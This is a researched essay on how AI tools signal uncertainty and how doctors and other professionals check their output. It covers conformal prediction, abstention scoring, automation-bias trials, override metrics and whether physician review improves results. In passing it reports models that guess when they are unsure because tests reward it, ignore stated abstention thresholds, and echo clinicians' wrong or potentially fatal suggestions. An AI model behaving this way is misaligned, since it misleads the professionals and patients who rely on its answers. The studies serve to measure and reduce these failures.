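These figures aren't error rates for ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, but each person tried a question only once, so the test doesn't measure how consistent people are. It does show why a hospital shouldn't assume that a tool with 97% accuracy will handle the next routine case, or the same case after a small change. The models' wording didn't consistently signal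 their failures. Anthropic's models expressed doubt in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged when they were right.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers instead of one. Unlike the other methods, it mathematically guarantees that, on average, these sets contain the correct answer at a chosen rate. For example, a clinic could set its skin-diagnosis tool to include the correct diagnosis for at least 90% of patients.

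1. The clinic collects 999 past cases with known diagnoses, none of which the developer used to train the tool.
2. For each case, it computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the tool gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the tool gave the truth little weight.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 900th. Suppose this is 0.85.
4. For each new patient, it lists every diagnosis that would score 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the tool gives a probability of at least 15%.

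A longer list of diagnoses means the tool is less sure. If it gives a patient 70% for eczema, 22% for psoriasis and 8% for a fungal infection, the doctor sees eczema and psoriasis. If it gives another patient 96% for eczema, she sees only eczema.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 999 earlier ones, her score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case her true diagnosis is on the list. The guarantee holds even if the tool's own percentages are badly calibrated, but a poor tool will produce longer lists.

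The promise holds only on average across all patients. Suppose 800 of the next 1,000 patients have light skin and the lists contain the right diagnosis for 95% of them, or 760. The other 200 have dark skin, and the lists contain the right diagnosis for only 70% of them, or 140. The total is 900, as promised, but patients with dark skin are six times as likely to have the right diagnosis missing from their list. The clinic can reduce this problem by choosing a separate cutoff for each group, provided it has identified the groups that matter and has enough past cases from each.

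The 90% applies to all the lists together, so lists with only one entry could be right less often. If a clinic wanted to let the tool act alone on those lists because they seem safe, it would have to measure their accuracy separately. The guarantee also lapses if the population changes, for instance when the clinic starts seeing more children.

The method suits diagnosis better than translation or grading. A tool can list the likely causes of a rash, but a sentence has too many acceptable translations to list. For an essay, the guarantee on a set such as "B or B+" could cover only the grade that a particular panel would give.

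### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests discourage AI tools from abstaining when they are unsure, though abstaining would seem the simplest safeguard. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Developers choose and tune models partly by their scores, so they end up favouring models that guess. Of ten influential tests the researchers examined, only one gave even partial credit for answering "I don't know".

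The version of the work published in *Nature* in 2026 shows how accuracy scores can mislead. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, it scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

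Kalai and colleagues propose that tests announce a confidence threshold *t* and charge *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The average score from answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model scores highest by answering above the threshold and abstaining below it. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points on average, by answering. At 70% it loses 0.2. With *t* at 0.9, the penalty rises to 9.

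Better scoring would not remove every error. Kalai and colleagues show that models make mistakes about isolated facts even when their training text contains no falsehoods, because a model cannot infer a person's birthday from the rest of the text if the date rarely or never appears there. A penalty for wrong answers would give developers a reason to let the model answer "I don't know" in such cases.

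### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Current models follow such instructions only roughly. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues told four leading models the scoring rule. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still answered too often, and at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored worse than a model that never answered. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that several leading models almost never abstained, even when extreme penalties made frequent abstention the best policy.

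Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, helps explain why a test of abstention can mislead a buyer. Moon tested 12 versions of small, openly published models, which are much weaker than the commercial systems that professionals use. With a threshold of 0.75 in the instructions, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. The models were responding to the phrase they had been offered and hardly at all to the stakes, since moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 with that line in place changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

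Poor self-knowledge was only part of the cause. In a separate test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give that answer. Their decisions still barely depended on the threshold.

Some models abstain more when their confidence is low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o, an older model, was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence, computed from its internal probabilities, was about 77%. Nobody had given it a threshold. A hospital that uses such a model without setting its own threshold accepts one it didn't choose and probably doesn't know about.

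Keeping the threshold outside the model is more dependable. The deployer takes the model's confidence, corrects it against cases with known answers, and has ordinary software withhold any answer whose corrected confidence falls below the threshold. Raising the threshold then can't produce more answers. The correction still has to be based on cases like those the system will handle. When Moon tuned it on one set of quiz questions and applied it to another, the result at a threshold of 0.75 was worse than just adding the "I abstain" line. A hospital would need to use its own cases, and repeat the correction when its patients or the model changed.

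### How people read the signals

A well-calibrated confidence figure is no use if the reader misunderstands it or never sees it. Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States online and showed each of them 40 questions with a language model's answers. Participants saw the model's explanation but not its internal confidence, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

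The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78 for the three models tested. The participants' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly erred by trusting the models too much. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling which answers were right. The models are several generations old, but newer ones also produce fluent text at any length, so there is little reason to think this problem has gone away.

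The researchers then began some explanations with "I am sure", some with "I am somewhat sure" and some with "I am not sure". Participants adjusted their trust accordingly. In the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Participants' own answers did not improve, however. Most lacked the knowledge to do better than the model, so learning that its answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one. They gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time, and when they gave a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model.

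A professional can, in principle, do more when a tool is unsure. A radiologist can compare an earlier scan or ask a colleague, and a translator can look up the term. The value of showing doubt therefore depends on what the reader can do about it and whether the workplace allows time for that. The wildlife study described earlier also suggests that, in doubtful cases, a hospital might do better to show the warning but withhold the answer until the doctor has formed a view.

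### Doubts that a number leaves out

Every method so far assumes that there is a right answer to be unsure about. Flynn (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, summarises an argument by Sylvie Delacroix and colleagues that many of the doubts professionals face are hermeneutic, meaning that the situation allows several legitimate interpretations. A teacher may wonder whether a student has misunderstood a text or read it through a different culture. A doctor may suspect that a patient is being abused at home and hesitate over what to ask. A percentage can often express epistemic uncertainty, which arises when facts are missing, but Delacroix and colleagues argue that it gives false clarity when the uncertainty is hermeneutic. They want tools to point out where interpretation is needed and suggest further questions, in language that each profession has worked out collectively.

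The essay is the stronger of the two examples because if a tool reports an 80% chance that the student has misunderstood the text, no later event will show whether it was right. Nobody can therefore check the tool's calibration. As with grades, the figure could at best predict what teachers would say, and the student might have good reasons to disagree with all of them.

The case of suspected abuse is less clear-cut. Whether someone is hurting the patient is a question of fact, and a doctor should act differently if the chance is 40% than if it is 1%. She can't work out from that number how to raise the subject, or what she owes a patient who denies the abuse and asks to go home. But part of her difficulty is that asking could endanger the patient, and that risk also has a probability, however hard it is to estimate.

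Another advantage of numbers, given too little weight in the argument, is that they can be shown to be wrong. The tool in the first example gave 90% confidence 1,000 times, and anyone with the records could count 220 errors. A message advising the doctor to consider the patient's social context cannot be tested this way, so a supplier could attach it to every record without risk, and doctors would soon stop reading it.

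Even a perfectly calibrated number can draw attention to the wrong question. A tool may correctly report that a wrist is broken, with 97% confidence, when the doctor should be asking how it broke. Better calibration would not help, because the tool was only asked whether the wrist was broken. A percentage for the fracture and a written prompt about its cause would serve her better than either alone.

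Written prompts of this kind can be tested too, even when the uncertainty isn't expressed as a number. Suppose a grading tool flags essays it classes as open to more than one reading. The school can have two teachers independently grade a sample of flagged essays and a sample of the others. If the teachers disagree just as often about both, the flag isn't picking out the essays that need a second opinion.

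## Making the human check a real check

Even a tool that indicates its uncertainty well will make some mistakes with high confidence, and the person reviewing its output has to catch them. Automation bias makes this harder, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of it. A professional makes a commission error when she adopts a wrong output without evaluating it, such as a dose the software miscalculated. She makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the software didn't flag it, such as a fracture on an unmarked scan. Requiring doctors to confirm every alert doesn't prevent omission errors, because an unmarked scan produces no alert.

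### Why people stop checking

Checking a tool feels like wasted effort when the tool is rarely wrong. Suppose a doctor takes five minutes to check each case properly and catches 80% of the tool's errors. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, she spends about an hour checking for each error she catches. If it is wrong in 2%, she spends more than five hours. Each error is just as harmful, but she may now go whole days without finding one, while patients wait.

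When someone reading a scan is juggling several tasks, her attention can drift from the scan to the tool's answer. Rosbach and colleagues cite findings of the same bias in people with a single task, and suggest that the difficulty of verifying an output may contribute.

Past success adds to the problem. If a tool has been right 200 times in a row, a doctor has good reason to expect it to be right again. But her trust is based on ordinary cases, and she may extend it to a rare disease or to the week after a faulty update. Her self-confidence matters too, because people tend to side with automation when they trust it more than their own judgement.

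### How wrong advice affects experts

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in AI would still follow bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026) describes their randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. One group received the recommendations unaltered, while the other received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

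*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. The patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered advice named amyotrophic lateral sclerosis instead and cited a muscle test that did not appear in the case.

Physicians given accurate advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given partly false advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but the partly false advice contained errors in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap on the cases with false advice was about 23 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM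 Clinician, so the effect on those who read the false advice may have been larger still.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap came from participants being misled and how much from their missing the help of accurate advice. And because everyone took the course, as Bihorac notes, it can't show whether the course helped.

An earlier American experiment did measure unaided accuracy. According to Bihorac, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) gave 457 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure and found that their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below its unaided level when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model. Accuracy recovered only a little when the clinicians also saw which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used.

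Advice can also shift a judgement without replacing it. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and to repeat the task after a two-week break with an AI estimate in view. They modelled the final estimate as a weighted average,

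*F* = (1 − *w*)*I* + *wA*,

where *I* is the expert's unaided estimate, *A* is the AI's, and *w* is the weight on the AI's. The two estimates turned out to have nearly equal weight. With *w* at 0.5, an expert who had estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would settle on 30%. That could affect treatment, because one common form of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Below that level, the test may miss a mutation and give false reassurance.

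Weighting an adviser and an expert equally is sensible if they are about equally accurate and make independent mistakes. But in this study the AI system made substantial errors on roughly half of the images, and its advice on those images should have carried less weight.

In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the correct side of the 25% threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing an incorrect AI estimate. This figure understates the risk because it is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If this mistake had been possible in only a fifth of the estimates, the experts would have made it in about 35% of those. But some experts might have changed their estimates after two weeks even without the AI. Overall, the AI improved their accuracy.

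### Forming a view first

One remedy is for professionals to form their own view before seeing the tool's. Many physicians interviewed for the 2022 study *Nothing works without the doctor* preferred to work this way. Bihorac reports that W. Michael Brode recommends it in a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, and asks developers to design their software to allow it.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders by having seventy American physicians work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Scores averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the physician did, against 75% for physicians using only conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so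 it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which are the parts a doctor acts on, the AI-first group scored 8.9% better, a significant difference.

Going first also affected the AI's answer, because physicians in that group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently. But in a sample of cases from both groups, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when they had been pasted in and 3% when they had not. A physician may therefore take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it is only repeating her own opinion.

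If a clinician gives the model a wrong opinion, it may drop a correct diagnosis. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, in 21 configurations, on 61 published hospital cases. When they added a clinician's list that left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. The misleading notes also included harmful next steps. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting repeated about a quarter of the ones expert raters judged potentially fatal. Telling three newer models that the clinician was unsure restored their lost accuracy.

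A simpler precaution is to hide the physician's view from the model until it has answered. Bihorac would ask vendors to demonstrate this by having the physician and the AI independently record their impressions of the same case, then showing what happens when they disagree.

This may not be enough, judging by an experiment in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers fixed the AI's recommendations in advance, so participants' answers couldn't influence them. They told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but reduced its real accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first, while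 the others recorded their own answer and could then revise it.

Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last ten recordings, participants who answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The answer-first group's unaided answers had not become significantly less accurate, but participants gave up better answers for worse ones. Their confidence in their unaided answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI, so Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that they doubted themselves instead of the tool. Only six of the 48 participants reported the AI's decline without prompting. The AI was always wrong at the end, so anyone who realised this could have scored 100% by reversing its answers.

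Real faults are usually less extreme than this one, which could make them harder to notice, though a doctor in a clinic has more information about the patient. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers can detect such failures more easily because they can monitor many cases at once. If a tool's accuracy falls from 96% to 88%, a doctor with 25 cases a week would get about three errors instead of one, which she could put down to chance, while a hospital with 1,000 cases would get about 120 instead of 40.

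On this evidence, forming a view before seeing a tool's advice does not reliably protect a professional when the advice is wrong. It is still worth doing in some cases, because a hospital can't tell how a tool changed a doctor's judgement without knowing what the doctor thought beforehand.

Another arrangement has the tool check the person. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians did their own work and an AI system flagged likely mistakes. Over time, fewer of their visits initially triggered a serious alert, which suggests they learned to avoid common mistakes. This arrangement lets clinicians form their own view first without adding a step. The remaining danger is that they may come to read the absence of an alert as approval and miss mistakes the tool didn't flag.

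### Pauses, explanations and warnings

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool to make people stop and think, for example by delaying its output or requiring them to record an answer first. Schlicker and colleagues found that this did not reduce over-reliance, though they cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which it did.

A pause also can't supply missing knowledge. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, object that these designs assume people know when they lack the expertise to judge an answer. A heart specialist reading advice about a kidney drug could wait a full minute and still be unable to judge it. Yang and Ma propose software that gives stronger warnings in fields where the user's declared expertise is weak. In their pilot, models given a computing specialist's profile intervened on 3% of computing questions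 and on all of the medical and legal ones. No people took part, so we don't know whether the warnings would improve anyone's decisions.

Explanations did little in Jabbour's experiment, possibly because a wrong answer can come with a persuasive explanation, as it did with the false muscle test in Qazi's trial. A physician could have caught that error by checking the case, which did not report the test. A tool that linked each claim to the relevant line of the patient's record would make such checks quicker. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found factual error rates of roughly 26% to 36% in clinical documentation and call for interfaces that support verification. Their recommendation has not yet been tested.

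Warnings about particular cases have better support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians with AI training into two groups. The physicians again diagnosed six cases with deliberate errors in three of the recommendations, which this time came from ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light, based on the average assessment of three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

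The trial tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. It may also overstate how much the lights help, because the researchers inserted the errors, and other models may spot an inserted error more easily than one they would make themselves. The mug-counting test described earlier showed that models from different companies can fail on the same question. A green light on a shared mistake would make the physician less likely to check it. The lights also give some authority, in practice, to three more models whose judgement she can't easily examine.

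### Planted errors and time to review

Deliberate errors can be useful in training as well as research. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of how physicians respond to advice, suggests showing new users a library of test cases chosen to reveal a tool's strengths and weaknesses. It does not specify how this would work in practice.

A hospital could go further and plant errors in ordinary work. It would then have to intercept any that a doctor approved, before they affected a patient. Planting errors would make checking more rewarding. If the tool is wrong in 2% of cases and planted errors raise the share to 4%, the doctor in the earlier example finds an error about every two and a half hours instead of every five. None of the studies described here tested whether this keeps people alert. Doctors might learn to recognise the planted errors, and would spend time checking outputs that the hospital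 had deliberately spoiled. If the hospital failed to intercept a planted error, a patient could be injured.

These studies didn't test caseload limits either, but there is some evidence that haste causes the problem such limits address. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, half of the images in each round had a time limit. Experts relied more on the AI's estimates under time pressure. They didn't give in to wrong advice more often, but when they gave in, their estimates were further from the truth. Results from other studies conflict, and some found that people rely less on automation when time is short.

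Even without a trial, an institution can check whether its staff can follow its rules. If a doctor must approve 120 drafts in an eight-hour shift, she has four minutes for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, she can check at most 80, even without a break. The hospital can reduce the list, add staff, or openly let the tool settle some cases under a deferral rule. If it does none of these, at least 40 drafts will go out without a proper check, and the doctor will have to choose which ones.

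### Measuring effective authority

Institutions often look at how frequently professionals override a tool, because software can count overrides automatically. The count is a poor measure of checking. Let *a* be the tool's accuracy, *O* the share of its wrong outputs that the professional accepts, and *U* the share of its right outputs that she rejects. The override rate is then

(1 − *a*)(1 − *O*) + *aU*.

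Very different values of *O* and *U* can produce the same total. Suppose two doctors each review 1,000 outputs from a tool that is right 90% of the time. For simplicity, assume that the doctors always replace a wrong output they reject with the right answer, and a right output they reject with a wrong one.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected, out of 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Right outputs rejected, out of 900 | 20 | 90 |
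| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong advice accepted (*O*) | 20% | 90% |
| Right advice rejected (*U*) | 2.2% | 10% |
| Correct final answers, out of 1,000 | 960 | 820 |

Doctor B rejects a tenth of the tool's correct outputs and a tenth of its wrong ones, so her choices are no better than random. Her overrides would look like independent judgement in a monthly report, but they make the results worse.

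The override rate also depends on the tool's accuracy. If accuracy rises to 98% and Doctor A keeps the same *O* and *U*, her override rate falls from 10% to about 4%. A manager might suspect she has stopped paying attention, even though she is checking as well as before.

Final accuracy can mislead too. Someone who approved everything would be right 90% of the time with the original tool, well ahead of Doctor B. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, call the success rate of the best such cheap strategy the "AI floor", and argue that testers should estimate it before using a task to assess people. For checking tasks, they recommend signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell right from wrong outputs from a general readiness to reject. Its usual measure is

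*d*′ = *z*(1 − *O*) − *z*(*U*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Doctor A scores about 2.85 and Doctor B scores 0. If Doctor A simply became more suspicious, she would reject more wrong outputs and more right ones, and her *d*′ could stay the same.

To estimate *O* and *U*, an institution needs cases whose correct answers it knows. It can use later test results, planted errors, or a random sample that a second professional reviews without seeing the tool's output. The sample has to include cases where the doctor and the tool agreed, since those include the tool's errors that the doctor accepted. Small samples give only a rough estimate. If a doctor catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%.

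A checker who accepts a wrong output might have made the same mistake without the tool, so it is useful to know her view before she saw the output. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) compares 800 judgements about diseases of the voice box before and after clinicians saw a card with an AI system's assessment. Clinicians corrected 99 of the 402 judgements that were wrong at first (25%) and abandoned 43 of the 398 that were right (11%).

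A hospital can keep the same kind of record and add whether the tool was right. It can then estimate how much authority the tool has in practice by taking the cases where the doctor's first view differed from the tool's and calculating the share in which the doctor adopted the tool's answer. The hospital should calculate this share separately for cases where the tool was right and cases where it was wrong. A doctor who adopts the tool's answer in 90% of the first group and 15% of the second is using its advice well, while one who adopts it in 90% of both is deferring to it regardless of the evidence.

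Averages across a department can hide large differences between people. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of people who mark brief arousals in sleep recordings, the typical participant adopted about 46% of the AI's signal, but individuals ranged from 10% to 78%. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, four of the five cardiologists became more accurate with the AI's advice, while the fifth started with low accuracy and didn't improve. Urging the whole group to be more sceptical could therefore have done more harm than good.

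The same doctor's checking can also vary over a day. If she accepts 20% of wrong outputs in the morning and 60% in the last hour of her shift, the tool has much more authority in that hour, even though she signs every report. The hospital could then move the riskiest reviews to the morning, or stop asking doctors to approve outputs at the end of a shift.

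## Medical diagnosis: does a doctor's final say improve the result?

A hospital whose doctors really check an AI tool's work could still get worse results than if it let the tool act alone. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist who once advised the White House on health policy, argued this in *JAMA* in August 2026 with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They contend that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports their prediction that autonomous AI could be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. They expect it to outperform both doctors who use AI and doctors who don't.

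The claim covers only cognitive work, since robots cannot yet perform surgery or deliver babies on their own. Much of the evidence comes from simulations. In 159 simulated consultations, expert physicians rated Google's interviewing system, AMIE, favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human physicians. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in about 16% of a subset of 302 cases. On 56 difficult cases, Microsoft's step-by-step diagnostic system was right about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

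The essay also cites a randomised trial with real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

Two of the four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual clinic, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. In an interview for Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel conceded that few of the studies took place in real clinics. He said this was because the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment makes such studies hard to run. The cardiologist Eric Topol judged that AI's superiority "remains unproven".

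### The arithmetic of overriding a good tool

A doctor who corrects some of a tool's mistakes can still make the overall results worse if she also overrides its correct answers. Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. The doctor who reviews them fixes 40% of its 100 errors, which adds 40 correct answers. She also wrongly overrides 5% of its 900 correct answers, which removes 45. Together they are right in 895 cases, five fewer than the tool alone. She may never notice the loss, because she did correct 40 wrong diagnoses.

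Let *a* be the tool's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor fixes, and *U*, as before, the share of its right outputs that she rejects. If she replaces each of those with a wrong answer, the final accuracy is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *aU*.

Her review helps only if the errors she fixes outnumber the correct answers she spoils:

(1 − *a*)*c* > *aU*, or *c* > *U* × *a*/(1 − *a*).

The tool gives *a*/(1 − *a*) right answers for each wrong one, which is 9 at 90% accuracy and 49 at 98%. A better tool therefore leaves the doctor fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to change wrongly. With *U* at 5%, the requirement soon becomes impossible to meet as accuracy rises.

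| Tool's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Correct answers spoiled | Share of errors she must fix to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 90% | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 95% | 50 | 47.5 | 95% |
| 98% | 20 | 49 | 245% |

At 98% accuracy, even a doctor who fixed all 20 errors would make the results worse by wrongly overriding 5% of the correct answers. At that override rate, the same is true whenever accuracy is above about 95.2%, however many errors the doctor catches.

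Even a good checker can make results worse once the tool becomes accurate enough. Doctor A in the last section improved on a tool that was right 90% of the time. If the tool's accuracy rose to 98% and she still caught 80% of its errors and rejected 2.2% of its correct outputs, then in every 1,000 cases she would fix 16 errors and make about 22 correct answers wrong, so the hospital would do slightly better without her review.

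The calculation's most doubtful assumption is that Doctor A's rates stay the same as the tool improves. Doctors may override a tool less as it proves reliable, as the radiologists in the lung-clot study did. If Doctor A came to reject only 0.5% of correct outputs, she would make about five correct results wrong in every 1,000 cases at 98% accuracy, and she would break even by fixing a quarter of the tool's errors. But a better tool's remaining errors may also be harder to spot, which would lower *c*. In practice, the radiologists' overrides helped in the 32,000-scan study described earlier, but in the fracture study the tool alone did slightly better.

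The formula also treats every error as equally harmful. If the AI is 98% accurate, a doctor who fixes 40% of its errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers will fix 8 errors and introduce 49 in every 1,000 cases. Her review would still be worthwhile if the average error she fixed was more than about six times as harmful as the average one she introduced. That is plausible if she catches missed heart attacks but orders some needless blood tests. But the errors she introduces could also be the more harmful ones, for example if she rejects a correct but rare diagnosis.

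Finally, the doctor doesn't have to review every case. Suppose the tool flags its 100 most doubtful cases, which contain 10 of its 20 errors, so its accuracy on them is 90%. To break even, she needs to fix 45% of the errors in those cases, compared with an impossible 245% if she reviews every case. The arithmetic is therefore a strong argument against giving a doctor the final say on every case, but a much weaker one against giving it to her on selected cases.

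### What 461 real visits can show

Emanuel and Baker-Butler put particular weight on a study of real patients. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined visits to a virtual urgent-care clinic run with Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital system. A chat system asked each patient about 25 questions, then combined the answers with the patient's medical record to suggest a diagnosis, tests, prescriptions and referrals. A physician then saw the patient by video and made the decisions. Experienced physicians later scored both sets of recommendations.

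The scorers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%. They preferred the AI's in 20.8% of visits and the physicians' in 11.3%, and scored the two equally in the rest. They judged 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions potentially harmful.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler conclude that physicians did worse than AI even though they had access to its advice. They leave out that the physicians had to scroll down to see it, and nobody knows how many did. If most never looked, the study mainly compares AI with unaided physicians. Because we don't know which advice the doctors read, the study can't show that they made good advice worse.

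The scoring had weaknesses too. The scorers could tell which recommendations came from the AI, and in more than half of the cases where the AI and the physician differed, the first two scores were so far apart that a third scorer was needed. K Health, which makes the system, paid for the study, and its employees took part in the scoring. The scorers defined optimal care partly as following guidelines, which favours a system with guidelines built into it, though they did allow for circumstances such as a patient's travel plans. Nobody followed the patients to see who recovered. In a Harvard test of OpenAI's o1-preview, the physicians who judged the diagnoses didn't know which came from people, and the results still favoured the AI, according to Fortune (2026).

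Zeltzer and colleagues also included only symptoms on which the AI had already proved accurate, such as coughs and urinary infections, so it was likely to do well. They then excluded 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, about a fifth, because the system had withheld its recommendations when it could not determine with confidence whether the patient needed an emergency department. The results therefore apply to a tool that passes its doubtful cases to a doctor, not to one that treats every patient.

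The detailed scores give some reason to combine the AI's judgement with the physician's. At least one of the two received the top rating in about 86% of visits, nine percentage points more than the AI alone. A doctor who always knew which recommendation to follow would therefore have beaten both. The results hint at how she might choose. The AI was better at ordering the right tests, following guidelines and spotting warning signs. Physicians did better when patients changed their story between the chat and the video call, and when a diagnosis depended on seeing the patient. If a doctor disagrees with the AI because she has learned something new, the clinic could have her enter it and see whether the tool's answer changes. These scores suggest she should be slower to overrule the tool when she disagrees on the same facts.

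### Experiments that combine people and AI

One study of one clinic can't establish a general rule, so the *JAMA* paper also relies on reviews of many experiments. The best known is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results on tasks where people outperformed the AI, but gave worse results than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that physicians working with medical AI did no better, on average, than the AI alone.

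We would expect this pattern from the arithmetic, and some people who want doctors to stay in charge accept it. The Massachusetts Medical Society's *Towards a Medical Superintelligence* reports that Adam Rodman, a Harvard physician who defends doctors' responsibility, has said that clinicians using AI failed to beat AI alone in multiple trials and sometimes lowered the quality of its decisions.

The *JAMA* paper offers algorithm aversion as an explanation. This is people's tendency to distrust advice from software even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. About three quarters of studies have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. In the formula, aversion raises *U*, the share of good advice that a doctor rejects. Automation bias makes her accept advice too readily, which also hurts the result, by lowering *c*. A doctor can have both biases, rejecting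 good advice when she feels sure about a case and accepting bad advice when she doesn't.

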